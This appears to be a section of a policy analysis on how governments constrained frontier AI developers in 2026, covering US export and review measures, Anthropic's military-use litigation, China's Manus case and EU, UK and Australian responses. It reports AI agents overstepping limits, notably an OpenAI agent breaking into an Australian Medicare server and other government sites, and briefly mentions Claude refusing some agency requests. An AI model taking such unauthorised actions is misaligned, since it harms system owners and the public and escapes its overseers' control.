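OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the rules for Mythos 5, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it was starting with a "limited preview" at the government's request, and Sam Altman announced the change on social media with the words "Bad news". The Center for American Progress quotes both statements and adds that on 8 July Axios reported a "green light" from the administration for a broad launch.

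OpenAI lost about twelve days by agreeing to the government's request. Nobody has reported an order, a threat or a legal basis for the request. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future releases. The company had been proposing closer voluntary cooperation with the government since early 2025, so it may have had its own reasons to agree.

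Still, officials made the request two weeks after they had taken a competitor's best products off the market. OpenAI must have known the possible consequences of refusing, even if nobody mentioned them, and could have turned down the same request more easily in May.

### The unpublished August framework

Agencies finished the framework for reviewing covered models on schedule, by 1 August. An official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the text before the White House briefed them on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The companies at the briefing agreed to the framework, and the administration decided not to publish it.

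Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". Developers can submit a model, as close to its finished form as possible, for up to 30 days, and a mixed group of officials reviews it.

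During the review, the model reportedly sits in a high-security environment, and the developer's own staff have limited access to it. The limit on staff access would cover some of the developer's internal use of the model, but only for 30 days near the end of development. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators consider the terms on which companies release models but give too little attention to how organisations run them. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never on sale.

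The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models. If so, a company that publishes its weights would avoid a month's delay but might lose customers who want a model the government has reviewed. Chinese models would also fall outside the process, although officials worry about them a great deal. A voluntary review probably wouldn't cover them anyway, since DeepSeek is unlikely to submit an unreleased model to the NSA.

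The text of the framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice to Britain, whose testers had to wait for American testers in September. If the framework does prevent such sharing, an arrangement between companies and their own government also limits what an ally may learn.

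### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and for attempts by the models to enter systems they shouldn't. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

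None of this gives the government a say over customers or releases. The auditor answers to the company's board, and a company that broke its commitments would be embarrassed but not penalized. However, the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

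Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines are for setting up committees and procedures, and include no limits on what a model may be able to do and no consequences if an auditor finds that a model exceeds them.

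### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

The White House has denied that it approves releases, and Trump's order supports the denial by disclaiming any licensing requirement and creating no penalty for developers that stay out. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden describe the American approach as light-touch compared with the EU's binding law. They also see continuity with the Biden administration, which obtained voluntary testing commitments from developers in 2023. Companies may also want the review, because the NSA could find a danger early that the developer has missed, and the developer can tell customers that it has been through the review.

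Critics answer that a company can't freely refuse a government that has just shown what it can do. The Center for American Progress calls the result "voluntary" in name only and describes a licensing system built from an export order, a request and a secret framework. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually disagrees with the Center about regulation, also speaks of a "de facto licensing regime". This agreement between left and right lends the criticism some weight. Conner's later article in Lawfare adds less because he also wrote the Center's piece.

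Levi and colleagues point to a less overt pressure. A developer that stays out may be less likely to win government contracts, get federal help with cybersecurity, or become a trusted partner for another developer's model. Firms commonly accept worse terms to win a large customer, but the US government can also forbid them to sell to anyone abroad.

No developer is publicly known to have declined the review and released a powerful closed model anyway, so there is no direct test of whether the government would punish one that did. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence than critics suggest, because the company had given the government access to Fable before launch and still received the order. If the directive was a punishment for refusing to cooperate, it was for a refusal on the day, not for staying out of testing. Developers may have learned from the case that cooperating before a launch doesn't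 protect them afterwards.

Some of the measures were more voluntary than others. Joining the accord was voluntary, and submitting a model for review appears to be as well. OpenAI could have refused the request to limit GPT-5.6, but it couldn't estimate the risk of refusing. The June directive was compulsory. Together, the measures look more improvised than planned, since they included a postponed order, a letter sent without interagency review, and a reversal in under three weeks. A critic who treats them as one system has to assume that officials planned them that way.

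Frontier developers are in one respect worse off than companies under a formal licensing law, so "licensing" is not quite the right word either. They have none of the assurances of an applicant for an ordinary licence, who can read the criteria, usually knows how long the decision should take, and can often appeal. The Center for American Progress illustrates the danger of favouritism with a hypothetical case in which only one political party gets early access to a new model before an election. It has no evidence of such favouritism, but outsiders could not easily detect it because the framework is unpublished.

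The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of rules, which several proposals would address. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set a public process for restricting a model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill that would give oversight to a civilian agency. Under such laws, a government could still set conditions on a developer's customers, but the developer could learn the conditions in advance.

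### The forecasts of 2024

Some writers had expected the state to go much further. In his essay series "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI. He argued that start-ups could neither protect their models from Chinese spies nor be trusted with such power. He thought the companies might work for the state much as defence contractors do, and did not insist on formal nationalisation.

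"Soft Nationalization", an essay published that August by the research group Convergence Analysis, described a full government takeover of the companies as unlikely. It predicted that the government would leave them in private hands and combine partial controls over them as its security worries grew.

| Measure | Force | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rule, January 2025 | Binding, but dropped before companies had to comply | 2 |
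| Testing agreements, widened in May 2026 | By agreement | 1 |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Binding on agencies, not developers | 1, or 2 where officials help choose partners |
| Anthropic directive, 12 June | Binding, with a threat of prosecution | 2 by its terms, close to 3 in its effect |
| Mythos 5 exemption, 26 June | Binding list of approved users | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Request | 2 |
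| Review framework, August | By agreement, text unpublished | 1, or 2 where officials help choose partners |
| White House accord, 29 September | Promise by the companies | 0 |

The accord is at level 0 only because the scale has nothing lower. It isn't regulation, and the state doesn't do the testing.

"Soft Nationalization" clearly describes these events more accurately. The government used partial controls, mostly at level 2, and owns none of the companies. But if security concerns drive control, as the essay assumed, control should have tightened over the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed a series of break-ins by their own agents. Instead, the administration followed the July incidents with a voluntary framework and an accord in which companies promised to supervise themselves. Officials' general views on regulation and their fear of slowing American companies seem to have mattered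 as much as the danger.

It is too early to call Aschenbrenner's forecast wrong, because its date hasn't arrived. He expected the researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to pay for enormous computing clusters. The closest step so far is the reported rule that a model under review must stay in a high-security environment, with limited staff access, for at most a month. Private investors still pay for the clusters. As long as they do, and developers give the NSA early access to each model when it asks, the government gets much of what it wants without building or running anything.

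## Refusing military use

The export order, the request to OpenAI and the August review all concerned models for general customers. A few months earlier, Anthropic had been in a dispute with the same government over what the armed forces could do with Claude. If military customers are the reason the state gets involved, a company could avoid its involvement by refusing to serve them, and P3 would be false.

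A company can refuse to sell to armed forces, sell to them but exclude some uses, or sell to them on the single condition that the use is lawful. The US government now asks for the third arrangement, under which the company refuses no lawful use.

### How Google and OpenAI changed their policies

In 2017 Google took a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter the next spring asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. According to press accounts of the meeting, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

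A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. He added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, saying that the work might not fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

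The political consequences for Google were minor. In 2019 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Donald Trump, then in his first term, repeated the charge until he met Pichai. No agency excluded Google or gave it orders. Other contractors took over Maven, and in 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract.

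Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then dropped those words but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national-security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. By July, the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

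Neither Google nor OpenAI said that a government had pushed it into these changes, and the prospect of large contracts is explanation enough.

### What Anthropic sold and what it excluded

The most detailed public account of Anthropic's dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

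Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding. Both exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

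These terms would not have reassured a foreign government, since the ban on surveillance protected only Americans and the contract permitted hacking abroad. Even if a company restricts how its own country's military uses its AI for reasons of conscience, other countries may still see the company as one of that military's assets.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

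In his emails to the department, Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he was worried about the law as well as the model, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A promise to stay within the law would not resolve either concern.

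### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

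Congress passed that act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. The Commerce Department's rules under the act allow a supplier to reject such an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the phrase covers only matters like price and delivery. If officials had wanted a model retrained to refuse less, Anthropic could also have argued that it didn't supply that product. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has had to rule on these arguments.

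Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors, in a post, from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence.

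Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement. Sam Altman said that the department would run OpenAI's models on its classified network. He also said that the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance, and that the department already reflected these principles in law and policy. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked.

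If Altman's description is accurate, the department accepted terms from OpenAI that looked much like those it had refused from Anthropic. The two sets of terms may differ in what happens when the law changes. Limits that repeat existing law give a supplier little to enforce once Congress relaxes that law or the department's lawyers interpret it more loosely, whereas Anthropic wanted its exclusions to apply even to lawful uses.

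On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memo that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received such a designation before. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

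### The government's argument and Anthropic's

The government holds that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses takes part of that decision from them. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. There is also a practical problem, because people disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance" and somebody has to rule on the hard cases. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer with missiles on the way has no time to call a supplier. If several suppliers each wrote their own exclusions, commanders would also have to know which company's model was inside each tool before they could rely on it.

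Officials also worried about the model itself. A company with strong views on war trains Claude, and they feared that a later version might hesitate or refuse in ways that tests had missed.

Anthropic argues that sellers routinely set terms and that buyers who dislike them can go elsewhere. The department had worked under these terms for about two years without calling them a danger, and it had praised the product. A manufacturer also knows how its product fails. A helicopter maker that states a maximum load isn't choosing the army's missions, and Anthropic said it wasn't choosing them by limiting autonomous weapons. Restricting use to what is "lawful" is a weak safeguard if the government's own lawyers interpret the word, often in secret. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so it could have got what it wanted without punishing Anthropic. Anthropic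 called the punishment retaliation because it came the day after he publicly criticised the department.

These arguments conflict less than the insults suggest. The government's case shows that the government may insist on its clause and buy from someone else, which Anthropic never denied. It also gives some reason to keep Claude out of contractors' products, because ending a contract with Anthropic would not remove Claude from a military system that another supplier had built with it. It gives no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for payroll, and government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that part of his order. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work.

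Anthropic's right to set terms, for its part, doesn't prove retaliation. That depends on what moved Hegseth, and the courts have disagreed about it.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
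| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stays in force |

Lin had already suspended the government's measures in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She interpreted the 2010 law as a defence against covert sabotage, which did not cover a company arguing openly over a contract. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it couldn't access the model once the department had installed it. Its remaining argument was a lack of "trust", which officials based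 largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin concluded that they had punished the company for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment.

She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first, and that the department had broken its own rules. Those rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the department free to stop buying Claude.

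Lin saw the threat to use the Defense Production Act as another sign of pretext, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. A company could be both, though, because a customer that depends on a supplier has more reason to fear a refusal, and might reasonably consider compelling the supplier or replacing it. The threat is harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its own model, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army.

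The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the second designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supply during a conflict. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

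In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Anthropic's training of Claude was enough, because it might constrain military operations even if the company never touched an installed model. The majority also ruled that the missing notice was a harmless error, and that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that the 2018 law required malice too, and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

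The two courts read the same incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic fixed the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the refusals among the evidence that persuaded the appeals court. The majority also relied on a claim that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. According to Lin, an executive had asked about one operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

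The majority has a reasonable case on the wording of the 2018 law, but its treatment of the missing notice is harder to defend. In August the same court had ruled that the department should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice before labelling it a "Chinese military company", and had refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference. Five weeks later the court made that assumption about an American company.

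Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same panel or by the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three reversals are weak evidence unless we know how many similar requests the court turned down. As of December 2026, no decision on the request is known.

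For now, Anthropic has beaten one designation but is still subject to the other. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". The department can still tell its contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it.

### Whether refusal was the cause

Anthropic's case doesn't show that every company which refuses the military gets punished. Google walked away from Maven and from the cloud contract under the same president, and it received no such designation. But the two cases differ in several ways, and they can't show which of the differences mattered. Google let a contract run out, while Anthropic wanted to keep working with the military on its own terms. Claude was already inside the department's systems and its contractors' products. Anthropic's chief executive argued his case in the newspapers, and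 Hegseth's department had just made "any lawful use" a rule for everyone.

The courts disagree about the motive for the measures against Anthropic. If Lin is right, Anthropic's public criticism prompted them, and a company that refused the same clause quietly might have lost only the contract. If the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing the clause was enough to prompt them. Neither ruling concerns a company that had declined to sell to the department in the first place, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that an existing supplier takes a serious risk when it refuses part of what the military wants.

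The best test would be a leading American developer that has never sold to the armed forces, but at present there isn't one. Four have Pentagon agreements, and Meta opened its models to defence agencies in 2024. The closest case is OpenAI before 2024, which banned military use without any agency acting against it. However, its models were much weaker then, and the government wasn't using such powers against any other developer either.

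Hesai says it sells to no military, yet the Pentagon's label makes it ineligible for some government contracts and financial assistance. The August ruling sent the decision back to the department without removing the label. As with TikTok, officials distrusted the state behind the company, and its choice of customers did not protect it. Foreign governments could apply the same reasoning to an American developer.

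A developer that sold nothing to the military would avoid disputes over contract terms, but the government could still intervene. The Defense Production Act can apply to what a business supplies to any customer, and an army can use the same general-purpose model that banks and hospitals use. The export order of June 2026 covered products for the general public and did not concern terms for military use.

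Accepting every lawful use doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid government intervention either. OpenAI signed a contract on those terms, and four months later officials still asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the September ruling may let the government act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations. Because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, officials could call a company's model unreliable even if the company had signed whatever contract the department wanted, though they would have less reason to do so while relations were good.

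The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the company's exclusion. In April, while Lin's first injunction and the second designation were both in effect, Amodei discussed collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports from around the same time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun to deploy Mythos.

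## How governments outside the United States respond

Anthropic's 2026 disputes were with its own government, which could give it orders, buy from it or stop buying. Most governments have weaker options because they use models from foreign companies. China is the main exception, since it has leading developers of its own.

### China and its own developers

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing can pressure a developer through cybersecurity reviews, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms. Beijing also has a reason to hold back, because a developer that answers mainly to officials may lose its best researchers. The Review expects tougher measures if a company becomes indispensable and resists guidance, if a model causes a serious incident, or if there is a crisis over Taiwan. It also says there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved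 in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. But China publishes much less about its armed forces than the United States does, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove much.

The best-known case of Beijing using its power over an AI company is Manus. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and in early 2025 released what it called the first general AI agent, which could research a subject, write code or build a website with little help. The agent ran on other companies' models, so Manus was not a frontier developer.

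In May 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where its parent re-incorporated, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move avoided American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. But Thubron's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* reports that the company kept engineers and researchers in Beijing and Wuhan. If so, Chinese officials had an easy way to put pressure on it.

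The American company Meta bought the AI startup Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In March 2026 China reportedly barred two of the startup's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country while officials examined the sale. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, told the companies to cancel it, citing national security in a brief statement. Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that Beijing had also been investigating possible breaches of its laws on export control and technology transfer.

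Meta said the purchase had complied with the law, but the companies unwound it. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that by August Manus had announced it would operate independently again. Manus also deleted user data created after 29 December 2025, so customers uninvolved in the dispute had to make backups. The founders were back in charge by September, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) says it was still unclear who would own the company. The Chinese technology company Tencent was a candidate to become the largest shareholder.

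The Chinese government made an American buyer give up Manus, a company registered in Singapore. This is almost the reverse of the TikTok case, in which the US government made a Chinese parent give up control of an American business. Manus's move to Singapore, which investors call "Singapore-washing" according to Small, satisfied American rules about where a company is based, but the Chinese government cared where Manus had developed its technology. None of the reported grounds concerned harm that the agent could do. Officials were worried about losing technology and skilled people to a rival, so Manus became an international security matter without any of the dangerous abilities that P2 is about.

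China also restricts the movement of people who work on AI. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, May 2026) reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. China had applied such rules to nuclear scientists and executives of state firms for years, but not to private companies. In September the government also began requiring approval for the spouses and children of certain executives, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026).

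Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover. The evidence is firmer for a separate set of published rules that took effect on 15 September. These rules, which are not specific to AI, allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that threaten "industrial or technological security" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026).

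These measures make sense if officials think an AI company's advantage lies in what its staff know. The US government tried to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models, which a company can do by closing accounts. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so Beijing has little reason to guard access to those models, but it can still try to keep the people who will build the next ones. Thubron reports that officials also told ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun not to accept American investment without approval.

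Foreign models face legal barriers in China. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow official limits on content, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, so it is hard to say how much the rules affect it.

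### The European Union's product law

The European Union has gone furthest in treating AI developers as regulated businesses. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from these duties.

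The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other set, mainly about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 says that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

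Mondaq describes the AI Office's requests for information as legally binding. But Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information", and under another part of the EU's rules, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request. Whether or not a company has to answer, a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

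The security questions followed the summer's break-ins by developers' own AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office wrote to the two companies because the documents they had volunteered did not satisfy it. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that product law usually applies to products on the market, and the main model behind the Hugging Face breach was never on sale.

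Beyond asking questions, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or order a recall in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. A recall could take a model away from every European customer, much as the June order took Fable away from everyone. Customers might see little difference between the two, but a recall would still be ordinary regulation, because the Commission would be enforcing a published law that applies to European, American and Chinese developers alike. The company would know the rules beforehand and could challenge the decision in court.

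### British testing by agreement

British officials learned about the most capable models earlier than the EU did, although they had no comparable legal powers. In May 2026, Britain's AISI was the only European authority to have tested Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the model but still had no access to it. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so the EU's access may improve once they do.

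A developer has good reasons to prefer AISI, whose staff know how to test for dangerous abilities and can't fine the company if they find any. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and also on Washington's since Trump asked in September that British testers wait their turn.

AISI has more freedom with models that anyone can use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how it and its American counterpart published their test results for Kimi K3 seven days after the model's release. Moonshot AI had not asked for government attention, but two allied governments examined its commercial product as a possible danger before the planned release of the full weights.

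### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia has no frontier developer, but it had to deal with OpenAI after one of the company's AI agents broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records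 or personal information.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody noticed until OpenAI reviewed billions of old agent runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning made its way from a public inbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI finally emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not see the email for almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The government caused a little of the delay, but it could not have acted before 10 September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue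 agents by Australian inquiry*.

Kwon made that admission on 6 October at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, after the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had made the breach public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to attend. Kwon apologised at the start. He said the company had waited because it wanted to establish the facts first, and that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter for technical people. By then OpenAI had identified at least five Australian government websites that its agents had accessed. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

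OpenAI now says it will report such incidents before it fully understands them. It told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case. Outsiders can't easily check what either company says about its own record.

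Australia treated the breach as an accident by a company. If a foreign intelligence officer had done what the agent did, it would probably have called the act espionage and complained to the officer's government. Australia set up a task force, began a review of government systems, and considered whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting of incidents. National cyber security officials took part in the response, but the main pressure on OpenAI came from politicians asking questions in public. This worked fairly well, perhaps because OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, but a company with no such plans could have ignored the questions.

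### Talks between governments

On 23 September 2026, three company executives briefed the UN Security Council, the body responsible for international peace and security. They were Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. The council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024.

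Amodei said misuse of AI and loss of control over it were important questions for the council. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better evaluation systems and common standards for testing models. Delangue was less alarmed, although his company had been the victim of such an incident. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he warned against "fear-based narratives" and thought the biggest risk was powerful AI in too few hands. He recommended open-source models as part of the answer, a position that favors his company, which hosts them.

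Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Council members disagreed about what to do. A day earlier, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

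In the terms of Buzan and his co-authors, company executives were asking an international audience to accept their own industry as a security matter. They did not persuade that audience's most powerful member to accept international control.

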